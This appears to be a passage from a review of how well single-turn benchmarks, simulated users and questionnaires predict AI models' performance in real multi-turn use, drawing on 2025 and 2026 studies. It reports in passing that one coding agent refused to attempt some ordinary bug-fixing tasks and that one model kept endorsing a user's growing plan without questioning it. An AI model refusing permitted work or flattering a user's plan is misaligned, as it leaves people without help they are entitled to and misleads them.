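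Participants make mistakes too. Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre behind HALIE, reported that some users stopped relying on a model after it gave them false information, while others changed how they used it. Still others ignored the false statements and described the model as helpful. An onlooker who checked the facts would have rated those conversations lower than the participants did.

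## Benchmark experiments: the same task in one turn and in many

When a computer can check the answer to a task, researchers don't need a judge. They give a model the complete request in one message and score its answer, then give it the same request in pieces over several turns and score the new answer. The task and the correct answer stay the same, so the difference in score comes from splitting up the request.

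Comparisons between different tasks can't isolate the effect of adding turns. On DistressBench, the crisis-support test, models averaged 0.742 on single-turn tasks and 0.685 on multi-turn tasks, but Rein and colleagues point out that the longer tasks may be harder or have more demanding checklists. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.732 between models' scores on single requests and in conversations. GLM-4-32B rose from sixth on single requests to first in conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. Here too, the choice of test items may explain some of the changes in rank.

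### A request in pieces

Most later experiments follow the design in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). In one of its school maths problems, Jay wants 60 snowballs and can build 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one more fact in each message. If the model answers before the user mentions the melting, it will give three hours, and that wrong answer becomes part of the conversation.

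The experiment covered 15 models and six tasks, including writing Python functions, database queries and summaries. The 13 models that did all six tasks averaged about 68 out of 100 when they got the complete request at once and 41 when they got it in pieces over several turns. Laban and colleagues put the average loss at 39%, and every model scored lower on every task. The rewording of the requests explains little of the loss, because models kept 95% of their original score when they got all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message. Models did worse in the conversations even though they got credit for the best answer they gave at any turn.

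Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and split the loss into two parts. "Aptitude", roughly the score a model reaches in its best tenth of runs, fell by 16%. "Unreliability", the gap between the best and worst tenths, rose by 112%, to about 50 points. On a pass-or-fail task, two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100, so aptitude can fall only slightly even if a model fails many more runs. Models that failed a problem in one conversation often solved it in another, so one conversation per model is a very small sample.

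The models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then build on their own wrong answers. Having the user restate every fact at the end raised scores, but they stayed below those for a single complete request. Two models also did much worse when the request came in just two pieces, although the 31 requests in that test were more complex than average.

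### What newer models lose

The models in that experiment are now old. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested nine newer ones and varied what the user did. The user could reveal facts gradually, correct an earlier fact (New York becomes Brooklyn) or switch to a related task (from finding a restaurant to booking a table). Every conversation ended with the original request, so the original answer still applied. These are the success rates for GPT-5.5, with each kind of change happening twice:

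| What the user did | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the complete request at once | 99% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Revealed facts gradually | 96% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Corrected facts | 97% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Switched tasks | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Gradual disclosure alone lowered GPT-5.5's maths score by only 3 points, whereas GPT-4.1 had lost 21 points on similar problems in the earlier experiment. The comparison is rough because the newer conversations were shorter. Search is the clear exception, with a loss of 19 points. Tack and colleagues suggest that leftover material from earlier tool calls can distract a model. The software column covers only 50 tasks, so its smaller differences amount to two or three tasks each.

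Some of the largest losses depended on the harness. With all three kinds of change, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 scored zero on software repair, though they scored between 56% and 84% on the complete requests. Tack and colleagues attribute such losses largely to agents reaching the limit of 100 tool calls per turn. They had doubled the limit for two other models that tended to reach it, and the score of one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, did not fall.

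Small models still score much lower when a request comes over several turns instead of one. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), Qwen3-4B's score fell from 86% to 54% on maths and from 78% to 28% on code.

Training can remove much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a method that recovered 75% to 100% of the gap, though it lowered the smallest model's single-turn performance. Training for conversation can therefore improve a model in ways that a single-turn score doesn't reflect. In *TURNWISE* (2026), Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues added 10,000 synthetic conversations to the training of a version of Olmo 3, a small open model. Its single-turn win rate against GPT-4 rose only from 23.9% to 25.1%, but its win rate at the end of conversations rose from 10.0% to 24.1%. This result violates Prentice's condition, because the single-turn score leaves out something about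 the model that affects its later replies.

### A model compared with itself

Graf and colleagues also measured how earlier conversation affects a model's answers to requests that have no single right answer. Each test ends with a request that makes sense by itself, such as to describe the winning play in a championship game as a sports commentator. The model answers it once as a fresh prompt and once after up to seven related exchanges, and a judge model picks the better answer. If the earlier exchanges made no difference, the answer given after them would win half the time.

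For nine of the ten models, the answer given after a conversation beat the model's own fresh answer less than half the time. The rates ranged from 34% to 53%, with GPT-5 Chat at 40%. None of these models needed to collect scattered facts, so the decline must have another cause. Style may be one, because GPT-4 had written the earlier replies in every conversation. A model that continued in GPT-4's briefer style might lose to its own longer answer, since this comparison did not correct for length.

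### When the model has to ask

In the experiments described so far, the user eventually supplied every fact, but a doctor has to work out what to ask. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026) turned 1,000 medical cases into lists of separate facts and had ten models diagnose them in two ways. In one, the model read the complete case. In the other, it had up to 16 turns to order tests and question a simulated patient, who revealed at most two facts per answer.

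In the experiment by Long and colleagues, the average success rate over all models and cases fell by about 20 percentage points, from 53% to 33%, a relative drop of 38%. That is almost the same relative drop as in the experiment by Laban and colleagues, but the cause is partly different, because a model doesn't learn about a symptom unless it asks.

Models also differed in how well they asked for information, which their scores on complete cases didn't show. GPT-5 mini diagnosed 75% of the complete cases and DeepSeek-v3.2 diagnosed 71%. When the models had to ask, GPT-5 mini uncovered 40% of the recorded facts and diagnosed 41% of cases, while DeepSeek uncovered 56% and diagnosed 47%. Meditron3-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with extra medical training, did slightly better than the original on complete cases (38% against 36%) but worse in consultations (13% against 27%). In both comparisons,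 a hospital choosing by scores on complete cases would have picked the model that did worse in consultations.

Long and colleagues also split the task between two models. Qwen2.5-7B, a weak model that asks many questions, questioned the patient, and GPT-5 mini made the diagnosis. Together they solved 58% of cases. GPT-5 mini solved 52% when it did both jobs under the same procedure, and Qwen2.5-7B solved 27%. This supports the view that asking and diagnosing are separate skills. However, more facts did not always lead to more correct diagnoses, as GPT-5 had the highest success rate in ordinary consultations after uncovering only 44% of the facts.

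### Large losses, similar rankings

Every model's score can fall without changing how the models rank. The table below shows how many pairs of models swapped places between the one-turn and multi-turn tests, based on the published scores.

| Experiment | Models | Average in one turn | Average over several turns | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues, six tasks | 13 | 68 | 41 | 7 of 78 |
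| Long and colleagues, diagnosis | 10 | 53 | 33 | 6 of 45 |
| Graf and colleagues, wins against GPT-4 | 10 | 59 | 57 | 2 of 45 |
| Tack and colleagues, search | 9 | 47 | 35 | 1 of 36 |
| Tack and colleagues, database queries | 9 | 74 | 64 | 12 of 36 |

In four of the five comparisons, the single-turn and multi-turn tests ranked the models similarly, although the scores themselves agreed poorly or imperfectly. This supports single-turn tests more than the papers' titles suggest. The rankings agreed partly because the models differed so much. The first experiment ranged from a small Llama model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and almost any sensible test would put those two in the right order. The models were closer in the database comparison, where eight of the nine scored between 72% and 80% on the complete requests. With only 100 questions, even rerunning the single-turn test would probably have changed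 the order of several pairs.

Averaging over tasks also made the single-turn and multi-turn rankings agree more. When the task was writing calls to other software, 29 of the 105 pairs of models in the experiment by Laban and colleagues changed order. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14 points higher than the much older Claude 3 Haiku when requests were complete, but 20 points lower when they came in pieces. A buyer who needs a model for one kind of work therefore has less reason to trust the single-turn ranking than the table suggests.

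Some papers compare how models rank by single-turn score with how they rank by the points they lose in conversation. Li and colleagues, in the study that replaced models' earlier replies with "Acknowledged", found that the two rankings don't match. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) similarly finds that the highest-scoring models at answering questions from retrieved documents aren't necessarily the ones that lose least. These results don't by themselves show that models rank differently in conversation, because a model can lose the most and still be among the best. In the first experiment in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 31 points, more than any other model, and still came third of 13 in conversations. The second paper also finds that a strong model can lose its entire advantage over weaker ones, which matters more to a buyer.

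### Eight turns of debugging

The best evidence that leading agents can change rank comes from software repair. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven agents 72 bug-fixing tasks from 42 code repositories. A simulated user opened each task with a complaint, sometimes a vague one such as "The export looks off", and sometimes guessed the cause wrongly. After every turn, the researchers ran the repository's tests, and the user's next message depended on which tests still failed. The table shows the share of tasks that each of the four leading agents had solved after a given number of turns. The first column comes from 42 separate tasks with ordinary, complete bug reports.

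| Agent | Separate one-turn tasks | 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.6% | 31.9% | 47.2% | 66.7% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.3% | 25.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 80.6% |
| Grok-4.6 | 59.5% | 18.1% | 43.1% | 66.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.9% | 12.5% | 38.9% | 70.8% | 81.9% |

Claude Fable 5.1 led after one turn, but GPT-6 Astra led by the eighth. The average score across all eleven agents rose from 18% after one turn to 72% at the end. The one-turn score greatly underestimated final performance because the first message was incomplete. In the comparison by Laban and colleagues, the single turn contained the complete request, so its score overestimated performance in conversations.

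No agent could have solved all the tasks in one turn. In 22 of them, the user mentioned a second bug only after the agent had fixed the first, so the highest possible first-turn score was 69%. Other tasks had requirements that the user had not mentioned in the first turn. In one, the user complained that a date object could not be saved in a common data format and suggested an option that returned text. The agent added one, but the tests required a particular name for it, which came up only in the third turn. An agent may therefore fail such a task in the first turn despite doing everything the user asked, while one that passes has probably inferred more from the code or guessed well.

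The final order of the leaders is also much less certain than the percentages suggest. GPT-6 Astra solved 59 tasks, Claude Opus 5 and Grok-4.6 solved 58 each, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 55. These four finished within six points of each other, and some of Fable's failures were refusals to attempt the task. Among all 55 pairs of agents, Wu and colleagues found a statistically reliable difference in only 5 after one turn and only 5 at the end.

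With that much noise, the first turn predicted the final order of the eleven agents poorly. Of the 55 pairs, 28 kept their order, 21 reversed and 6 tied on one measure or the other. The second turn predicted it much better, with 42 pairs in the same order and 10 reversed. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the final total includes every task solved by the second turn. Even so, a tester who can't run eight turns may gain a lot from running two instead of one.

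Which agent is best also depends on how much the user minds extra turns. Wu and colleagues' main score gives full marks for success on the first turn and less for each later turn. With a limit of five turns, success on the third earns 0.6 and success on the fifth earns 0.2. A turn in which the agent changes no code, such as one where it asks a question, counts as half a turn. On this score, Claude Opus 5 came first (0.640), Claude Fable 5.1 second (0.593) and GPT-6 Astra fourth (0.561). The first-turn leader is therefore still a good choice for an impatient developer. The score also reliably separated 17 of the 55 pairs of agents, so it made better use of the same 72 tasks.

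### Helpful replies that lead to a bad answer

Conversations can also go wrong when every reply looks helpful. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 490 scenarios in which the user's requirements grow, change or conflict. In one, the owner of a one-person gym, who knows only basic web programming, wants to build a booking page, then asks for a waiting list, online payments, subscriptions and analytics. A model that the paper calls OAI-5.5, presumably GPT-5.5, described the waiting list as a natural next step, and a judge who saw only that reply would have had no reason to mark it down. The model then described online payments as a reasonable next step, and by the end it was still saying that a basic version was realistic in one weekend if the owner kept it very small. Kimi-K2.5 instead stopped and told the owner that there was a mismatch.

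Nine models each passed between 43% and 60% of the scenarios. The pass criteria are partly a matter of opinion, because a model can fail for helping with the user's latest request when the researchers think it should have questioned the whole plan. Human reviewers checked 100 scenarios and accepted the criteria for 89 of them.

To test whether the conversations caused the failures, Chen and colleagues took 320 cases in which one of four models had failed consistently. They put all the user's facts and the final question into a single prompt. The models then consistently passed half of the cases. As a control, the researchers did the same with cases the models had passed.

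| What made the conversation difficult | Failures that became passes | Passes that stayed passes |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about several people or things kept changing | 81% | 91% |
| Requirements from different turns conflicted | 78% | 92% |
| A firm rule overrode the user's usual preference | 55% | 73% |
| The request kept growing | 34% | 55% |
| The plan went ahead although its basis was in doubt | 2% | 14% |

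In the first two rows, the models could handle the facts when one prompt contained them all, so a single-prompt test would overstate how well they cope with such problems in conversation. In the last row, the single prompt was the harder test. Only 1 of the 64 cases that failed in conversation passed as a single prompt, and only 3 of the 22 that passed in conversation passed again. The models that had questioned the plan during a conversation mostly stopped doing so when they were given everything at once. Perhaps raising a doubt in an earlier turn made a model more likely to object later.

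These results concern the level of performance and can't show whether the order of the nine models would change, because Chen and colleagues did not rank them on single prompts. The order did vary with the type of difficulty. OAI-5.5 was the best model at applying firm rules over preferences (73%) but the second worst at questioning a doubtful plan (12%).

### Another model's conversation

Chen and colleagues also compared live conversations with replayed ones on 200 matched cases. The average pass rate was 36.5% in live conversations, 35.0% when the tested model wrote every reply to recorded user messages, and 32.5% when it received a whole earlier conversation, including an assistant's replies, and wrote only the last response. By these averages, replayed history looks like a reasonable and cheaper substitute for live conversation.

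The individual verdicts contradict this. Chen and colleagues selected cases in which one model had passed in its own live conversation and another had failed in its own. They then gave each model the other's history and counted how often its verdict flipped to match the other's. As a control, they gave a model a recording of its own earlier conversation.

| What the tested model received | Failures that became passes | Passes that became failures | Flips in the control |
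|---|---|---|---|
| The other conversation's user messages | 46% | 54% | 4% |
| The whole conversation before the last reply | 63% | 60% | 0% |

The control rates were low, so chance variation explains very little of this. Even the user's messages alone had a large effect, because the simulated user had written them in response to the other model. For example, if that model had warned about the budget, the user's next message might answer the warning.

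Averages can hide these flips because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that in 100 scenarios, model B fails 30 that model A passes and passes 20 that A fails. If B is given A's entire conversations, then at the rates in the table, about 19 of those 30 failures become passes and about 12 of those 20 passes become failures. If the other verdicts stay the same, 31 verdicts change but B's pass rate rises by only 7 points. If A and B had each passed 25 scenarios that the other failed, B's pass rate would have risen by less than one point.

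The same example suggests that replayed history makes models harder to rank. A's real lead over B is 10 points, but it shrinks to about 3 when both models continue A's conversations, because B now starts from A's earlier decisions, good and bad. The order is still correct, but a tester would need far more scenarios to detect it. Explaining why a particular conversation failed is even harder, since the model that wrote the history may have caused the failure.

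Replaying history does less harm when the final request doesn't depend on it. Graf and colleagues replaced the GPT-4 replies in their conversations with replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and retested six versions of Olmo 3. No score moved by more than about 2 points, and the ranking hardly changed. A model writing a sports commentary can ignore a mediocre answer from three turns earlier, but the gym owner's last question is harder to answer well if an assistant has already agreed to the payments and the subscriptions.

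## Trials with real people, and how well simulated users stand in for them

In most of the benchmark experiments, a language model played the user. A simulated user costs a few cents per conversation and never loses patience, but the results apply to real use only if people would behave in much the same way. Several teams have checked this by giving people the same tasks.

### Ten medical scenarios

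In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a health problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

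The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, who each played the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions they had in mind. It randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most relied on an internet search or their own knowledge.

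When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group named one in a little under half of cases.

The differences were smaller for choosing a course of action. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases and their users in fewer than 44.2%, with no significant difference between the users and the control group. In a summary on their website, Bean and colleagues write that "people are better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial supports this for naming a condition, but not for deciding whether to call an ambulance, which probably matters more to a patient.

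### Where the answer was lost

The table follows the relevant conditions from the model to the user's final answer. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Model alone named a relevant condition | Model mentioned one in conversation | Relevant conditions the user listed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
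| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55 to 0.67 |

The figure in the second column is about 26 percentage points lower than in the first, partly because users left facts out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

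An even larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Models did so in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included one, so at least half of the users who had seen a relevant condition did not list any. The choice was difficult because the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Users listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

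This second loss is a problem for anyone who rates conversations by reading them. A judge who gave a model credit for mentioning a relevant condition would pass about 69% of these conversations, roughly twice the share in which the user identified one. Rating the whole conversation instead of one reply would not correct this, because the failure was in what the user took from the conversation.

The models rank differently in each column of the table, but this is only weak evidence that their solo scores rank them wrongly. Command R+ came last both alone and in its users' answers, and chance could explain why GPT-4o and Llama 3 swapped places. With only three models, the trial gives much better evidence about how close solo scores are to users' scores than about whether the two put models in the same order.

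### Exam questions and simulated patients as forecasts

Bean and colleagues also checked whether exam questions would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score on them with its users' results in the matching scenario. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so they were little help in predicting which scenarios users would struggle with.

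For the second test, the researchers replaced each participant with a language model that received the scenario and consulted the chatbot. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, nearly twice the rate for people. They were also far too uniform: for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), a study of simulated participants in behavioural trials, also notes that synthetic responses vary less than human ones.

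Scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were only slightly easier for people. When the simulated success rate for choosing a course of action was 10 points higher, the human rate was 2 to 3 points higher on average. For naming conditions, there was no relation. These estimates have wide margins of error because each comes from only ten scenarios. They also compare scenarios rather than chatbots, so they don't show whether tests with simulated patients would have identified the best chatbot.

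### Whether the result still holds

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and its models are now very old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether their users would do better too. The diagnosis experiments with simulated patients suggest that a model that asks more questions should reduce the first loss. It is less obvious that asking more questions would reduce the second loss, which depends on how clearly the model tells the user which possibility to take seriously.

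The scenarios were also vignettes, so the trial is open to the same doubt as the medical studies that found a know-do gap. Nobody was ill, and participants were paid £2.25. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully than a participant working from a written description, or might be too frightened to think clearly, so the trial could have underestimated or overestimated how well real patients would do.

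*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health chatbot, launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases with no human users. In 52% of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. According to Advisory Board (2026), a health-care research firm, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the product is designed for follow-up questions, which add context, and not for a single response to a scenario. The objection is reasonable, but participants in the Oxford trial could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked and still did worse than the models did in a single response.

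Trials with medically trained users have had better results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can recognise a plausible diagnosis, so both losses in the Oxford trial should be smaller for them.

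Expertise doesn't entirely remove the second problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 pairs of decisions about skin conditions. The invitation didn't warn them that some of the model's answers were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate, but they also relied on it when they shouldn't have.

There is still little evidence from real patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that none of the conversations met the safety criteria for interruption by the supervising physicians, who made corrections or additions in up to six of them. The research took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, so it shows that such a chatbot can take a history under supervision but doesn't show whether patients benefit.

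*The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is a closer successor to the Oxford trial. It enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025. According to the trial listing on Veeva, participants gave a first answer without help and then used either DeepSeek or a search engine. Comparing their answers before and after should show how often a chatbot corrects a mistake and how often it causes one.

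### Quiz questions with and without a person

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) ran a similar comparison outside medicine, using 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions alone. People also answered them while chatting with one of the two models, and earned ten cents for each correct answer.

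When the models answered alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. The gap shrank to 9 points when people used the chatbot from the start, and to 5 points when they first tried each question by themselves. The solo scores ranked the two models correctly but greatly overstated the difference between them when people used them. A company choosing between them might prefer Llama, the smaller model, if it is cheap enough.

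The gap between the two models shrank because people using GPT-4o, the stronger model, got some questions wrong that it answered correctly alone, while people using Llama corrected some of its mistakes. GPT-4o users did worse than the model alone on 57% of questions and better on 15%. Llama users did worse than the model alone on 39% and better on 44%.

Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone but that a user got wrong with its help. Most of these errors began with how the user posed the question. The model had given the right answer in only 36% of the conversations, and often the user had asked a slightly different question or left out a number that the problem required. In the medical trial, more of the errors arose after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Chang's multiple-choice format may explain the difference, since matching a reply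 to one of four options is easier than choosing among several possible illnesses.

Only 34% of the conversations went the way a benchmark assumes, with the user typing the question almost as written, the model answering and the user submitting that answer. When the models were tested alone and had to reply with a single letter, their accuracy differed from that of their users by 21 points on average. When they could reply freely, as in a chat, the difference fell to 10 points. A single-response test can therefore predict users' accuracy better if the model gives the kind of response that users see.

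Adding a simulated user improved the forecast of real users' accuracy only after the simulator was trained on real conversations. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user on questions set aside for testing, and correlated its accuracy on each question with that of real users. The correlations were 0.41 when the chatbot was GPT-4o and 0.39 when it was Llama. The chatbots' free-text accuracy with no user had higher correlations, 0.49 and 0.61. The untrained simulator rarely made the mistakes people make, so it greatly overestimated how well they would do. Training it on real conversations raised the correlations to 0.63 and 0.65, which for Llama is only slightly better than using no simulated user.

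### People and simulators as customers

The most detailed comparison of people with simulated users uses tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. The agent has to follow company policy and use tools to change orders or bookings, and an automatic check compares the final state of the database with the expected one. A language model normally plays the customer. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers instead. The participants covered all 165 tasks three times, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators.

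The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. A developer who used that simulator would see a failure rate of about 22% instead of 36%, and would miss roughly four in ten of the failures. Four models trained specifically to imitate people gave success rates below 63.6%, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

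Simulated customers were much easier to serve. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o when it simulated the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people were polite in 15% of theirs. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person typed only a name and postcode, ran into an authentication error and wasn't sure which order it was, so the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o gave the details in full sentences and finished in three turns.

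Simulators also reacted differently from people when something went wrong. When the agent pulled up the wrong booking, a person repeated "Wrong reservation". After a similar mix-up, GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to the booking it had found. An agent whose users never object to its mistakes gets little practice at recovering from them, and the theory suggests that recovery can matter more than the error rate.

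More capable models do not necessarily simulate users better. Outside the GPT family, models with higher Arena scores did not reliably behave more like human customers. A more detailed prompt, which told one simulator to reveal information gradually and show frustration, made some of its habits more human and others less so, and reduced its overall similarity to people.

The multi-turn scores in the earlier benchmark experiments may be too high for the same reasons, but this isn't certain because some of those simulators followed unusual rules. Laban and colleagues' simulator revealed at most one fact per message, and many real users would reveal more.

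### When the customer and the database disagree

After each conversation, the person who had played the customer said whether the agent had completed the task. These people judged 70.6% of the runs that had failed the automatic check to be successes, about the same share as for runs that had passed (67%). They judged the other 33% of passing runs to be failures or only partial successes.

Either verdict could be wrong. The check requires an exact match with the expected database, so it can reject a solution that a customer would accept. But the customer can't see the database and may believe an agent that wrongly says it has issued a refund. Some of the 33% were probably correct refusals. People could answer in the survey that company policy had prevented the task and that the agent had explained this clearly, and 81% of the runs given that answer had passed the check.

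Simulated users' ratings were also poor substitutes for people's. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey, it overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale's range and the agent's overall performance by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A company that uses a simulator both to hold the conversation and to rate it may therefore overestimate the agent at both steps.

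The study shows that one agent's score with simulated users didn't match its score with real people. Zhou and colleagues did not have people test a second agent, so they couldn't check whether simulators rank agents correctly. If every agent gained about ten points from a cooperative simulator, the ranking would stay the same. It would change if some agents were much better than others at dealing with terse or confused people, because a cooperative simulator doesn't test that ability.

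### Whose behaviour a simulator imitates

Averaging results over people hides differences between them. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria complete 18 of tau-bench's shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. In the United States, they compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

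The agent succeeded on 50.6% of the first group's tasks and 39.4% of the second group's. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), though the team could recruit only 22 older speakers of the second dialect. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2% and did not differ significantly.

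The researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at six levels of difficulty, from those the agent always failed with a simulated user to those it always completed, so its average success rate with the simulator was 50% by design. Its success rate was almost exactly the same with real speakers of Standard American English, but about 11 points lower with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who relied on a single simulated user would see only one success rate and would not discover that the agent served one group worse.

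Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulators underestimate success on the hardest tasks. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that it had always failed in simulation. Some of this gap is probably an artefact of how they picked the tasks. They classed a task as hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs, but an agent with a 20% chance of success on each run would still fail all five about a third of the time. The agent would therefore have done better on some of these tasks in a second round with the same simulator. The comparison between dialects doesn't have this problem, because both groups drew from the same 18 tasks.

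The agent's score also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of shopping tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two companies testing identical agents could therefore report scores about nine points apart if they used different simulators.

Conversations with simulated users and with real people also failed for different reasons. The team examined 45 failures of each kind and judged the agent alone to be at fault in 48.9% of those with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. The user was the main cause in 62.2% of the failures with people, often through a misunderstanding or by carrying out only part of the instructions. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might neglect its ability to notice when a customer has misunderstood.

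### A more favourable result

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for simulated users. It collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine models. In each conversation, a person either worked on a maths problem with the model as tutor or wrote a document, such as an email or a blog post, with its help. The conversations averaged about seven turns and lasted more than 20 minutes, and each person then rated the model out of ten. GPT-4o then played the users in new conversations with the same models, and an AI rater scored the results.

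A basic simulator behaved much like the ones on tau-bench. In the maths conversations, its messages averaged about 90 words, compared with 16 for real people. Dou and colleagues then gave the simulator a profile of each user, covering traits such as message length, how the person gave feedback and, for documents, the kind of text they wanted. This raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a real one.

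These correlations compare 27 averages, one for each model at each difficulty level or on each type of document. They are evidence of rank agreement, which the tau-bench studies couldn't provide, but the result for documents is weaker than it looks. People gave similar ratings to all the models except two small ones, Phi-3 small and Phi-3 medium. If people rated those two lowest on every type of document, a simulator that also put them last and ordered everything else at random would average a correlation of about 0.52. The basic simulator's 0.55 is only slightly higher, so the profiles may account for most of the simulator's ability to tell the remaining models apart.

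The profiles also gave the simulator a large advantage, because Dou and colleagues extracted them from the same conversations whose ratings it had to predict. A company launching a new product has no such conversations, but it could collect some once and reuse the profiles to test later models, as Dou and colleagues did when they ranked 18 assistants, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus. This reuse is sensible, but it depends on people talking to the new model much as they talked to the old one.

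Even with perfect profiles, much would depend on chance. In 34 cases, two people worked on the same maths problem with the same model, and in 35% of these only one of them reached the right answer.

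## What models say in described cases against what they do as agents

Watching an agent deal with hundreds of real people is slow, and testing whether it would harm them is also risky. Safety testers therefore often describe a situation to the model and ask what it would do, or which action is right, much as a doctor might be asked how to treat a patient described in a vignette. The testers grade the answer and infer from it how the model will behave.

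One item in TrustLLM, a widely cited test of this kind, puts the model in the role of a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and follow the parents' instructions. Picking the second option shows that the model can identify what babysitters are supposed to do. It is much less clear what that answer shows about how the same model behaves when it is running a company's email.

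### Why the answers may not carry over

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that safety questionnaires lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure what they are meant to measure. An extraversion questionnaire, for example, has construct validity if people who score high on it also behave in a more extraverted way. A safety questionnaire would need a similar link between a model's answers and its behavior, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify two assumptions behind that link.

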